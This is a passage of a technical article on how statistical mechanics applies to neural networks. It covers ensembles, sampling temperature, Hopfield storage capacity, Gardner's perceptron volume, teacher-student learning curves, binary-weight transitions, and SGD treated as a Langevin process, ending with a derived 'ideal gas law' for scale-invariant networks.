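# Macrostates and Microstates in Machine Learning: Does Statistical Mechanics Explain How Models Behave?

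## What are microstates, macrostates and ensembles, and what do they correspond to in a neural network?

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the probabilities of the arrangements its particles can take. Nobody can track every molecule in a litre of gas, but its pressure, volume and temperature are enough to predict most of its behaviour. Ludwig Boltzmann and J. Willard Gibbs worked out why in the late nineteenth century. Their method needs little physics. It requires a set of detailed configurations, a probability for each, and a way of grouping them.

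A neural network is also a large collection of simple interacting parts, and physicists have treated it as one for over forty years. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) shows that the Hopfield network, a model of memory that John Hopfield published in 1982, has exactly the same energy function as a spin glass, a kind of disordered magnet. Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton for discoveries behind machine learning with neural networks. Without fixed definitions, it is hard to tell which work in this field derives results about learning and which only borrows terms from physics, because a word like "temperature" now has several unrelated meanings.

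### One hundred coins

Toss 100 fair coins in a row and write down each result. The exact sequence of heads and tails is a *microstate*, one complete detailed configuration. All the sequences with the same number of heads form a *macrostate*, a set of microstates that share the value of some measured quantity. The number of microstates in a macrostate is its *multiplicity* $W$. For $h$ heads among $N$ coins,

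$$W(h) = \frac{N!}{h!\,(N-h)!}$$

and the *entropy* of the macrostate is the logarithm of that number, $S = \ln W$. Physicists multiply by Boltzmann's constant to get physical units; machine learning has no use for the constant. The University of Illinois' *Entropy, microstates, macrostates, and the second law* describes entropy as a measure of the information one throws away by reporting only the macrostate. The logarithm makes entropies add: two dice have 6 × 6 = 36 joint states, and ln 36 is ln 6 plus ln 6.

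The 100 coins have $2^{100}$ possible sequences, about 1.27 × 10³⁰, all equally probable. One of them is all heads. About 1.0 × 10²⁹ contain 50 heads, so that macrostate has a probability of about 8%, and the macrostates from 40 to 60 heads have a combined probability of about 96%. These macrostates are more likely than all heads only because they contain far more sequences.

With 10,000 coins, the chance of exactly half heads falls to about 0.8%, because the probability is spread over many more macrostates. But a result near half becomes more likely. The chance of landing outside the range from 40% to 60% heads drops from about 2 in 10 billion with 1,000 coins to about 10⁻⁸⁹ with 10,000. The range that holds 96% of the probability narrows to between 49% and 51% heads.

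Near the centre, the standard deviation of the fraction of heads is $1/(2\sqrt{N})$: five percentage points for 100 coins, half a point for 10,000. Further out the decline is much steeper, because for large $N$ the multiplicity grows exponentially,

$$W \approx e^{N s(q)}, \qquad s(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the fraction of heads and $s$ is the entropy per coin. At $q = 0.5$ the entropy per coin is 0.693, and at $q = 0.6$ it is 0.673. The gap of 0.02 looks negligible until $N$ multiplies it in the exponent. At 100 coins the 60% macrostate has about a seventh as many sequences as the even split. At 10,000 coins it has fewer by a factor of about 10⁸⁷.

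A few numbers can describe a large system when nearly all its microstates agree on those numbers. For example, nearly every sequence of 10,000 coin tosses gives nearly the same value for any property that depends smoothly on the fraction of heads, so we can compute that value without seeing the sequence. *Typical behaviour* is what nearly all the configurations do, as opposed to the rarest or worst one.

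The argument requires the coins to be independent, or close to it. If they were all glued together so that they landed the same way, the fraction of heads would always be 0 or 1, however many coins there were. The argument also covers only some questions about the system. For example, someone who knows the macrostate can still only guess whether the seventeenth toss came up heads.

### Energy, free energy and a magnet

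An *ensemble* is a probability distribution over microstates. For the coins it was uniform. In most physical systems the microstates differ in energy, and a system that has settled into equilibrium with surroundings at temperature $T$ follows the *Gibbs distribution* (many authors call it the Boltzmann distribution):

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{-E(x')/T}.$$

Here $E(x)$ is the energy of microstate $x$, $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $T$ is in units of energy. Hohm shows that at very high temperature all microstates are equally probable, while near zero only those with the lowest energy have any probability. The usual justification, which *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) also gives, is that this distribution has the largest entropy compatible with the constraints on the system. When the constraint is the average energy, using this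 distribution means assuming nothing else about the system.

Now group the microstates again. If a macrostate contains $W$ microstates, all of energy $E$, its total probability is $W e^{-E/T}/Z$. Since $W = e^{S}$, this equals $e^{-(E-TS)/T}/Z$. The combination in the exponent is the *free energy*,

$$F = E - TS,$$

and the macrostate with the lowest free energy is the most probable one. A macrostate can win by having low energy or by having many microstates, and temperature sets the exchange rate between the two.

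A magnet shows the trade at work. Each of its $N$ atoms carries a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1), and the average of the spins is the magnetisation $m$. In the Curie–Weiss model, which Hohm solves, every spin interacts equally with every other, and without an outside field the energy per spin is $-m^2/2$ when $N$ is large. Up and down spins count exactly like heads and tails, with $q = (1+m)/2$. The free energy per spin is therefore

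$$f(m) = -\frac{m^2}{2} - T\,s(q),$$

and setting its slope to zero gives $m = \tanh(m/T)$. Above $T = 1$ the only solution is $m = 0$: disorder has so many more microstates that it wins. Below $T = 1$ two new solutions appear, one mostly up and one mostly down, and these have the lower free energy. At $T = 0.9$ the magnetisation is about 0.53 in size, and at $T = 0.5$ about 0.96.

Temperature is the *control parameter* here, the quantity an experimenter varies. Magnetisation is the *order parameter*, a measured quantity that is near zero in one phase and clearly non-zero in the other. The change at $T = 1$ is a *phase transition*, a change in macroscopic behaviour that becomes singular as the system grows without limit. For any finite $N$, $Z$ is a finite sum of smooth functions, so nothing in the model jumps or has a kink. Hohm notes that a bucket of water is also finite, with about 10²⁵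 molecules, but freezes so sharply that the difference has no practical importance.

A *crossover* is a rapid change that stays smooth however large the system becomes. If the same spins are placed in a line and each interacts only with its two neighbours, with strength $J$, the free energy per spin of the infinite chain is $-T\ln(2\cosh(J/T))$, which has no singular point at any temperature above zero. The average agreement between neighbours still rises from 0.46 at $T = 2J$ to 0.96 at $T = J/2$, so someone who measured only at those two temperatures could easily mistake the crossover for a transition. *Statistical Mechanics of Spike Trains* (2026), which applies the free-energy method to the firing patterns of neurons, therefore describes its changes of regime as qualitative changes or "finite-size crossovers". Artificial networks are also finite, so distinguishing a crossover from a transition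 takes evidence from networks of several sizes.

### The parts of a network

A network's *weights* are its adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function. The lists that the layers produce are called *activations*. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

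The *loss* $L(\theta)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on its training data. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) lowers it in small steps. At each step the computer picks a random batch $\mathcal{B}$ of examples, works out which direction in weight space reduces the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights a little that way:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_{\mathcal{B}}(\theta_k).$$

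The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. Because the batch is a random sample, each step is right on average and individually noisy.

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of around 100,000, and gives each token in the text a vector. In every layer an operation called attention updates the vector at each position with a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. The final layer turns the last vector into a score $z_a$ for every token $a$ in the vocabulary. During training the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, summed over positions and averaged over the texts. When the model writes, *token sampling* draws the next token with probability

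$$P(a) = \frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}}.$$

As Hohm points out, this is a Gibbs distribution in which a token's energy is minus its score. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second at $T = 1$ and 7.4 times as likely at $T = 0.5$. After a token is drawn, the model adds it to the text and computes new scores.

### Four ensembles that share one vocabulary

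There is little doubt about what fluctuates in a gas, but machine learning has at least four candidates, and papers often conflate them.

| Ensemble | Microstate | Candidate macrostate | Source of randomness | Meaning of "temperature" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights reached by training | One setting of all the weights | Training loss; length of the weight vector | Choice of batches, and the starting weights | Effective temperature: strength of the training noise, set mainly by learning rate and batch size |
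| Random tasks or initialisations | One draw of a data set or of starting weights | Average error; correlations between outputs | The draw itself, frozen afterwards | None from the draw alone |
| Activations in a forward pass | All the token vectors of one document at one layer | A few summary measures of the cloud of vectors | Choice of document | No standard meaning |
| Generated texts | One exact text | All texts with some measured property, such as length or topic | The draw of each token | Sampling temperature: the number that divides the token scores |

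The weights of a trained network come closest to the textbook set-up. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, study networks whose output does not depend on the overall length of the weight vector. They treat weight vectors as the microstates and the loss as the energy. If the gradient noise is equally strong in all permitted directions, training at a small learning rate settles into a Gibbs distribution over the direction of the weights, with temperature $\eta_{\text{eff}}\,\sigma^2/2$, where $\eta_{\text{eff}}$ is the learning rate divided by the squared length of the weight vector and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Real SGD noise is far from equal in all directions, so this result does not establish whether ordinary training produces a Gibbs distribution.

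Random tasks and initialisations involve a different kind of randomness, called *quenched disorder*, which stays fixed while everything else fluctuates. In a spin glass, for example, the interactions between spins are random but fixed, so physicists first average over the spins for a given set of interactions, then average over the interactions. The replica method, which Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala (2026) present in *Thinking of Neural Networks Like a Physicist*, approximates such averages of a logarithm. The result describes behaviour across random problems or random networks of a given design, and applies to a single one only to the extent that nearly all of them behave alike.

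The same object can play different roles in different studies. Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, notes that the spins in earlier work usually stood for weights. Li instead treats the neurons as spins and uses the weights of one network as the fixed interactions between them, which makes the weights part of the disorder rather than the microstate. The temperature Li varies is a parameter of this artificial spin system, distinct from both the noise of training and the temperature a user sets when sampling text.

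Activations are stranger still, because a forward pass, the computation from input to output, normally contains no chance at all. The same network and the same document give the same activations every time (leaving aside numerical quirks of the hardware). Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, get their ensemble by running 96 long documents through each network. They then reduce the vectors of a document at a given layer to two numbers,

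$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} C^2}}, \qquad d_C = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr} C^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the offset of the document's average vector from the average of the other documents, and the covariance matrix $C$ records how the vectors spread within the document. The first number says how easily one could tell the document from the others. The second counts, roughly, the directions along which its vectors vary: if they vary equally along $k$ directions, $d_C = k$. These are macrostate variables in the plain sense that vastly many sets of vectors share the same pair of values. Whether they predict anything about what the model writes is an empirical matter. Song and colleagues also describe the movement of the pair from layer to layer with an equation that has a noise term, but the noise there stands for the detail that the two numbers leave out,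 and no heat bath or random draw produces it.

For generated text, the Gibbs formula holds exactly for each token, given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these token probabilities, each with its own normalising sum that depends on the earlier tokens. Sampling at $T = 0.5$ is therefore different from squaring the probability of every complete text and rescaling, which a Gibbs distribution over whole texts would require. Text also has no macrostate given by physics, so someone has to choose which property to measure.

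Mixing up the rows leads to mistakes. Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't change the weights. Lowering the learning rate changes which weights training reaches, but we can't infer from that alone how varied the model's answers will be.

### The physics-to-learning dictionary

In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2027) collect the usual translations between deep learning and statistical physics in an eight-entry dictionary. They label the physics side of all eight "analogy", but their discussion treats some of the correspondences as much stronger than others.

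| In learning | In physics | How far the match goes, according to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Energy | An analogy: the loss depends on the data and can change with the training procedure |
| Weights | Microscopic variables, such as spins | Part of the same analogy |
| SGD noise | Effective temperature | An approximation for small learning rates; it ignores momentum and fails for large batches |
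| Flat minimum: low loss over a wide region of weights | High-entropy basin | A heuristic; simple measures of flatness can change while the network's function does not |
| Sharp minimum: low loss in a narrow region | Low-entropy metastable state | SGD typically leaves it sooner, though some kinds of noise reverse the preference |
| Over-parameterisation: more weights than the data require | Limit of infinite size | Derivations exist for infinitely wide networks; finite width remains a frontier |
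| Interpolation threshold: the point where a model can first fit its training data exactly | Phase transition point | Rigorous in linear regression and similar models; an analogy for deep nonlinear networks |
| Lazy-to-rich transition: from barely moving weights to neurons that specialise | Crossover resembling symmetry breaking | Whether it is ever sharp depends on the model |

The correspondences that have been proved concern limits and simple models. The clearest case is infinite width, where, as with the huge number of coins above, random fluctuations average out and a few quantities obey their own equations. Even this case slightly overstates the match with real networks, because a network can have more weights than its data require and still be far from infinitely wide.

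Calling the loss an energy is the most common analogy and, on its own, the weakest, because any function of the weights can serve as the energy in the formula. The analogy is informative only if someone also shows that training visits weights with the probabilities that the Gibbs distribution assigns, and Huang and Deng themselves expect SGD often to settle into a non-equilibrium steady state. All eight entries concern weights and training, and none covers sampling temperature or the texts that a finished model produces.

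## What can statistical mechanics derive exactly about simple learning machines?

The most precise results in this field concern two very simple machines, Hopfield's associative memory and the perceptron, which is a single artificial neuron. Physicists can calculate how many patterns each one can store and how fast a perceptron learns a rule from examples. Most of these results are exact only for machines of infinite size.

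### Storing patterns in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network has $N$ neurons, each with a state $S_i = \pm 1$ and a connection to every other neuron. To store $P$ patterns, its designer sets the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ by Hebb's rule,

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\nu=1}^{P} S_i^{\nu} S_j^{\nu},$$

which makes the weight positive if the two neurons have the same state in most of the patterns. Each neuron then repeatedly takes the sign of the weighted sum of the other neurons' states. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, shows a network of 400 neurons that stores a picture of the letter A along with 31 random patterns. From a noisy A, it settles within a few steps into something close to the stored one.

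The microstate here is the state of all the neurons, and the weights are quenched disorder. With some noise in the updates, the network reaches a Gibbs distribution with energy $-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij}S_iS_j$. The order parameter is the overlap with a stored pattern $S^{\nu}$, which is the average of $S_i S_i^{\nu}$ over the neurons. It is 1 for perfect recall and near 0 for no recall.

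When the network is in a stored pattern, each neuron receives a signal of size 1 with the correct sign, plus interference from all the other patterns. Horner and Kühn (1996) argue in *Neural Networks* that, under Hebb's rule, this interference acts as Gaussian noise with variance $\alpha = P/N$ when $N$ is large. At $\alpha = 0.138$, the noise reverses only about 0.4% of the neurons at the first step, but each reversed neuron changes the input to all the others and may reverse more of them.

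Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky solved the model for infinite $N$ in 1985. With noiseless updates, the storage limit is about 0.138 patterns per neuron, so a network of 10,000 neurons can hold roughly 1,380 random patterns. Just below this limit, errors stop spreading and about 98% of the neurons end in the right state, but just above it the network settles into states that have nothing in common with the stored pattern.

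This limit is specific to Hebb's rule. Kinzel notes that a network of the same size with other weights could store up to two random patterns per neuron. Those weights are not symmetric ($W_{ij} \neq W_{ji}$), so the network has no energy function and the equilibrium method no longer applies to its neurons.

### Gardner's volume

In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner took the patterns as given and asked how many settings of the weights would store them. Each setting of the weights is then a microstate.

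A perceptron with weight vector $J$ gives an input $x$ the label $\operatorname{sign}(J \cdot x)$. Only the direction of $J$ matters, so the possible perceptrons lie on a sphere in $N$ dimensions. Each labelled example restricts $J$ to one side of a plane through the centre, which rules out half the sphere. The *Gardner volume* $V$ is the fraction of the sphere consistent with all $P$ examples, and $\ln V$ is the entropy of the macrostate "fits every example". The control parameter is again $\alpha = P/N$, now the number of examples per weight.

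The Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli had already found in the nineteenth century how many of the $2^P$ possible labellings a perceptron can produce. Divided by $2^P$, his count equals the probability that $P-1$ fair coin tosses give fewer than $N$ heads. If the labels are random, this is also the probability that the perceptron can fit them all. A perceptron with 100 weights can therefore almost certainly fit 150 random labels, but it has less than one chance in a thousand of fitting 250. The threshold sharpens around $\alpha = 2$ as $N$ grows, because the fraction of heads in a long run of tosses approaches one half.

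Gardner got the same value of 2 with a method that also works on problems where direct counting is impossible. Simply averaging $V$ over training sets doesn't reveal this threshold, because each random label halves the volume on average, so the mean of $V$ is exactly $2^{-P}$ for any $\alpha$. Yet above $\alpha = 2$ almost every training set has $V = 0$. Urbanczik (2002) concludes in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* that rare training sets with very large volumes must account for the whole average.

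The remedy is to average $\ln V$ instead. This is the *quenched average*, while averaging $V$ first and taking the logarithm afterwards is the *annealed average*. Logarithms are hard to average, so the replica method uses the identity

$$\langle \ln V \rangle = \lim_{n \to 0} \frac{\partial}{\partial n}\langle V^n \rangle .$$

For a whole number $n$, $V^n$ is the volume available to $n$ copies of the perceptron that all fit the same examples. The average of $V^n$ over the examples depends only on the overlaps between the copies. Gardner assumed that every pair of copies has the same overlap $q$, found the best $q$, and then treated $n$ as continuous and took it to zero. The overlap $q$ measures how similar two randomly chosen solutions are. It approaches 1 as $\alpha$ approaches 2, because the region of solutions shrinks towards a point.

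If each weight can only be +1 or −1, a perceptron holds one bit per weight, so it cannot store more than one random label per weight. The replica method puts the actual limit at 0.83 labels per weight. Urbanczik derives an upper bound of 0.85 by a separate argument and reports good agreement with simulations.

### Learning from a teacher

Random labels only test memory. To study learning, physicists use the *teacher-student model*: a teacher perceptron with fixed weights $B$ labels random inputs, and a student perceptron with weights $J$ has to recover the rule from those labels. If both vectors have squared length $N$, the overlap between them is

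$$R = \frac{J \cdot B}{N}.$$

Student and teacher disagree on an input only if it falls between their two dividing planes, so the probability of error on a new input is

$$e = \frac{\arccos R}{\pi}.$$

A student with no overlap is wrong half the time, and one with $R = 0.9$ is wrong 14% of the time.

*Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (Ariosto, 2024) finds the likely error of a student chosen at random from all those that fit the training examples. It uses the annealed method, which takes three steps.

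1. Before any examples arrive, the volume of students at angle $\pi e$ from the teacher is proportional to $\sin^{N-2}(\pi e)$, or roughly $\exp[N \ln \sin(\pi e)]$ for large $N$. Nearly all students are at right angles to the teacher.
2. A student with error $e$ gives the right answer on one random example with probability $1-e$, and on all $P = \alpha N$ of them with probability $(1-e)^{\alpha N}$.
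3. The average surviving volume is the product, $\exp\{N[\ln\sin(\pi e) + \alpha\ln(1-e)]\}$. Because $N$ multiplies the whole bracket, nearly all the volume lies at the $e$ that maximises

$$\ln \sin(\pi e) + \alpha \ln(1-e).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $\pi\cot(\pi e) = \alpha/(1-e)$. At $\alpha = 10$ examples per weight, the error $e$ is 8.9%. When $e$ is small, the left side is close to $1/e$, so the error falls as $1/\alpha$.

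The true curve falls faster, as about $0.62/\alpha$. To see why, suppose nine examples in ten leave the surviving volume unchanged and the tenth cuts it to a tenth. A typical run of 100 examples contains ten cuts and leaves a volume of $10^{-10}$. The average over runs is $0.91^{100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-5}$, because the few runs with hardly any cuts contribute most of it. The annealed calculation therefore describes unusually uninformative training sets, while the quenched one describes the set a student is likely to have.

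The quenched formula has a similar form to the annealed one. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026), in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*, write it for a family of machines that includes the ordinary perceptron. The likely overlap maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-R) + \tfrac{1}{2}R - \alpha\,\langle s(p)\rangle,$$

where $s$ is the entropy per coin, as before, and $p$ is the probability that the student outputs +1, given only the part of its signal that it shares with the teacher. Close to $R = 1$ the first term is $\ln e$ plus a constant, just as in the annealed formula. The average of $s$, however, comes to $1.6e$, where the annealed formula has a cost of about $e$ per example. Maximising $\ln e - 1.6\alpha e$ gives $e = 0.625/\alpha$.

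This is the error of a random student among those that fit. Horner and Kühn compare it with three other ways of learning:

| Student | Error for large α | At 100 examples per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weights set by Hebb's rule | $1/\sqrt{2\pi\alpha}$ | 4.0% |
| Random perceptron that fits every example | $0.62/\alpha$ | 0.62% |
| Perceptron that separates the two classes by the widest gap | $0.57/\alpha$ | 0.57% |
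| Bayes-optimal vote of all the perceptrons that fit | $0.44/\alpha$ | 0.44% |

No single perceptron can carry out the Bayes-optimal vote. Picking the best perceptron rather than a random one reduces the error only slightly, because nearly all perceptrons that fit the data have almost the same error.

### The jump with binary weights

With continuous weights, the error declines smoothly and never reaches zero. If teacher and student both have weights of ±1, the error instead drops abruptly to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight. Géza Györgyi, and separately Sebastian Seung, Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby, derived this transition around 1990.

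Kinzel explains it in the limit of very noisy training, where the algebra is simple. The energy is the number of training errors, which in this limit is proportional to $\alpha e$ per weight. The entropy is the same as for coins, since a student with overlap $R$ agrees with the teacher on a fraction $q = (1+R)/2$ of the weights. The free energy per weight is therefore

$$f(R) = \alpha\, e(R) - T\,s(q).$$

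The teacher's weights have zero energy because they make no errors, and zero entropy because only one microstate matches them exactly. Mediocre students make errors, but there are far more of them, so with little data they have the lower free energy, as the disordered state of a magnet does at high temperature. When $\alpha/T$ passes 1.69, the teacher's state has the lower free energy, and the error falls from about 30% to zero.

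No students with intermediate skill fill the gap, because even one wrong binary weight makes a student very likely to fail on some training example. If a student has one of 10,000 weights wrong, its overlap with the teacher is 0.9998, which gives an error of 0.64%. Its chance of fitting all of 12,450 examples is below $10^{-34}$, and there are only 10,000 such students, so almost certainly none of them fits. With continuous weights, a student can be wrong by an arbitrarily small amount, so there are always imperfect students close enough to the teacher to fit every example.

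For noiseless training, the annealed calculation replaces $\ln\sin(\pi e)$ with the coin entropy and looks for the point where

$$s(q) + \alpha\ln(1-e)$$

is no longer positive for any imperfect student. That happens at $\alpha \approx 1.45$, where $R$ is about 0.7 and the error 25%. Beyond this ratio even the average number of wrong students that fit the data vanishes, so 1.45 is a safe upper limit. Between 1.245 and 1.45 the average is still huge, but rare training sets supply all of it, and a typical set leaves only the teacher. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) puts the quenched jump at 1.249, in agreement with the earlier prediction.

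The jump resembles grokking, a late and sudden improvement during training, except that it comes from adding data rather than training for longer. The calculation shows when the examples determine the rule, but it includes no training algorithm, and *The Dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a Simple Learning Problem* notes that a search may still fail to find the only weights left. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) cites a second threshold at 1.492, up to which the poor state remains metastable, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* left open whether any efficient algorithm can reach perfect generalisation between two such thresholds. Fitting binary weights is NP-complete in the worst case, as *Generalization learning in a perceptron with binary synapses* (2012) points out,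 so no known method is fast on every instance.

### Typical students and the worst case

Computer scientists had a theory of generalisation, *statistical learning theory*, before physicists began to study the problem. Its aim is to prove guarantees that hold for any distribution of inputs and for every student that fits the data, including the one that generalises worst.

The binary perceptron allows a direct comparison. There are $2^N$ students, and each one with error $e$ fits $\alpha N$ independent examples with probability $(1-e)^{\alpha N}$. The chance that any student with an error of at least $e$ survives is therefore at most $2^N(1-e)^{\alpha N}$, which becomes negligible once

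$$\ln 2 + \alpha\ln(1-e) < 0.$$

At 1.5 examples per weight, this guarantees an error below 37%, while the true error for random inputs is zero. The inequality matches the annealed formula except that it uses $\ln 2$, the entropy of all students, instead of $s(q)$, the entropy of the students with error $e$. Counting the students with error $e$ requires knowing the distribution of the inputs. The guarantee doesn't need that knowledge, and it also holds for finite machines.

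The two approaches sometimes give similar results. For continuous weights, Urbanczik reports that even the worst student that fits a typical training set has an error proportional to $1/\alpha$, with a larger prefactor. He found a much larger difference for some multilayer networks. For deep networks, Ariosto and collaborators averaged over data and considered only networks with an optimised last layer. Their bound for large training sets is several orders of magnitude tighter than classical ones and depends on the size of the last layer rather than the total number of weights. Aubin (2020), in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, connects the two theories more formally by relating Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels, to the ground-state energy of a spin glass.

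### What the derivations assume

The perceptron results assume that the components of each input are independent random numbers. Urbanczik argues that this is stricter than necessary, since the calculation only requires the weighted sum $J \cdot x$ to be Gaussian, and sums of many small terms usually are. But the weights that fit the data occupy such a tiny part of the sphere that it would be hard to prove they include no important exceptions. Structure in the inputs can also change the learning curve. In the model of *Generalizing with perceptrons in case of structured phase- and pattern-spaces*, stronger correlations within the inputs make the teacher's rule easier to learn at every $\alpha$.

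The binary jump depends on a stronger assumption, that the teacher has the same form as the student. In *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Sporre studied students smaller than their teacher, which has the same effect as adding noise to the training data. With a little noise, the perceptron still has a transition, but no longer to the lowest achievable error. With more noise, the transition disappears.

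The calculations also rely on *self-averaging*, which means that in a large enough system, one random training set gives nearly the same result as the average over all of them. The variance of the entropy per weight across training sets shrinks as $1/N$. Mace and Coolen (2018), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons*, simulated perceptrons of increasing size and saw the fluctuations in the teacher-student overlap shrink until its path looked deterministic. They caution that a specially constructed teacher might behave differently.

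Another weakness is that the replica method's derivation does not justify taking $n$ from whole numbers to zero. The assumption that all copies overlap equally also fails when there are too many random labels to fit. Several of the method's results have still held up. Schläfli's count confirms the capacity of 2, and Benatti and colleagues cite a rigorous proof of the teacher-student formula for Gaussian inputs and sufficiently regular output rules. Their own model does not meet those conditions and still relies on replica assumptions.

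Later researchers have mostly relaxed the assumptions about data and size. Ariosto describes models from around 2020 that the replica method can still solve, with inputs that come from random features or lie on a hidden low-dimensional surface. Ariosto's own work gives a closed formula for the error of a network with one hidden layer when its width and the number of examples grow in proportion. This is more realistic than the better-known theory of infinite-width networks, in which only the width grows.

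Benatti and colleagues kept the random inputs and the matching teacher but changed the output rule. Their perceptron models a simple quantum circuit that an ordinary computer can simulate, and its output alternates between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum increases. If the output alternates fast enough, learning is abrupt even with continuous weights. In one case the error falls from 49.999% to 19% at 3.21 examples per weight. Just before this drop, a typical student fits every training example but does no better than chance on new ones. Just after it, a standard inference algorithm that starts with no information about the teacher stays near chance, although the data now favour the good solution. With enough data the error returns to $0.625/\alpha$, whatever the rate of alternation.

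All these models have an order parameter because the theorist chose the teacher and can calculate the student's overlap with it. Pei (2025), in *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, matches spin-glass concepts to concepts from neural networks in general and finds no neural-network counterpart for the order parameter. A network trained on photographs or text has no teacher vector to compare it with, so theorists need some other quantity to measure.

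## Does training behave like a physical system in thermal equilibrium?

The perceptron calculations count the weights that fit a set of examples, but they don't describe how a network finds those weights, which real networks do by SGD. If SGD left the weights in a Gibbs distribution, physicists could work out the outcome of training from energy and entropy, without following each step. SGD does this only under strict conditions. Real networks mostly violate them, although some simple laws hold even then.

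### SGD as a noisy differential equation

A batch of $B$ examples gives an estimate of the gradient that averages $B$ random contributions. By the central limit theorem, the error of the estimate is roughly Gaussian, with variance $c/B$, where $c$ is the variance for a single example. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, use this to replace SGD with a differential equation. For a single weight it is

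$$d\theta = -\eta L'(\theta)\,dt + \eta\sqrt{c/B}\;dW,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, time counts training steps and $W$ is Brownian motion, a random walk with infinitely small steps. Physicists know this as a Langevin equation. They use it for a particle in a liquid, which slides downhill while the surrounding molecules knock it about.

Near a minimum the loss looks like a bowl, $L = a\theta^2/2$. Each step pulls the weight towards the bottom, which reduces its variance $v$ by about $2\eta a v$, and adds a random kick of variance $\eta^2 c/B$. The spread settles when the two are equal, at $v = \eta c/(2aB)$. A Gibbs distribution in the same bowl has variance $T/a$, so the *effective temperature* is

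$$T = \frac{\eta c}{2B}.$$

The variance of each kick is proportional to $\eta^2$, but at a lower learning rate the weight needs more steps to slide the same distance, so the temperature is proportional to $\eta$. Doubling the batch size halves the variance, so doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the temperature unchanged. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, raises the temperature. If nine tenths of a step carries over, Mandt and colleagues' formula gives a temperature ten times as high.

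With many weights, $c$ becomes a matrix $C$, the curvature $a$ becomes a matrix $A$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the weights satisfies

$$\Sigma A + A\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C.$$

If the noise is *isotropic*, meaning equally strong in every direction, the solution is $\Sigma = TA^{-1}$, which gives exactly the Gibbs distribution for this loss. Otherwise, each direction can have its own temperature. For example, if the noise is proportional to the curvature, the weights spread equally far in all directions, even though the loss rises much faster in some than in others.

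The derivation requires Gaussian noise, small steps, a bowl-shaped loss and noise that stays constant throughout the bowl. The Gibbs form also requires isotropic noise, and *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states this condition explicitly. Training must last long enough for the spread to settle, and Mandt and colleagues warn that their assumptions often fail early on, while SGD is still searching for a minimum. The time it takes to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier, so even a settled distribution may describe only one bowl out of many. Mandt and colleagues found that the covariance formula closely matched the measured spread for linear regression on wine-quality data, but this is the easiest case because the loss is a single bowl.

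### The neural ideal gas law

The most detailed case for the analogy comes from Sadrtdinov and colleagues and their scale-invariant networks, whose output doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector. Ordinary networks come close to this when they contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. The researchers train such networks with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, and define three quantities for a network with $d$ weights and a weight vector of length $r$:

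- Pressure is the weight-decay coefficient, $p = \lambda$.
- Volume is half the squared length of the weight vector, $V = r^2/2$.
- Temperature is the same as before, $T = \eta\sigma^2/(2r^2)$, with the noise variance $\sigma^2$ taken per direction at length 1.

Lengthening the weight vector doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component along it. Every noisy step is therefore at right angles to the vector and, by Pythagoras' theorem, makes it longer. The gradients of a scale-invariant loss shrink as $1/r$, so noise in the $d-1$ perpendicular directions adds $\eta^2\sigma^2(d-1)/r^2$ to the squared length at each step. Weight decay removes $2\eta\lambda r^2$. The length stops changing when

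$$2\eta\lambda r^2 = \frac{\eta^2\sigma^2(d-1)}{r^2}.$$

Dividing both sides by $4\eta$ gives

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{r^2}{2} = \frac{d-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2r^2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad pV = RT \quad\text{with}\quad R = \frac{d-1}{2}.$$

This has the same form as the law for an ideal gas, whose molecules don't interact.

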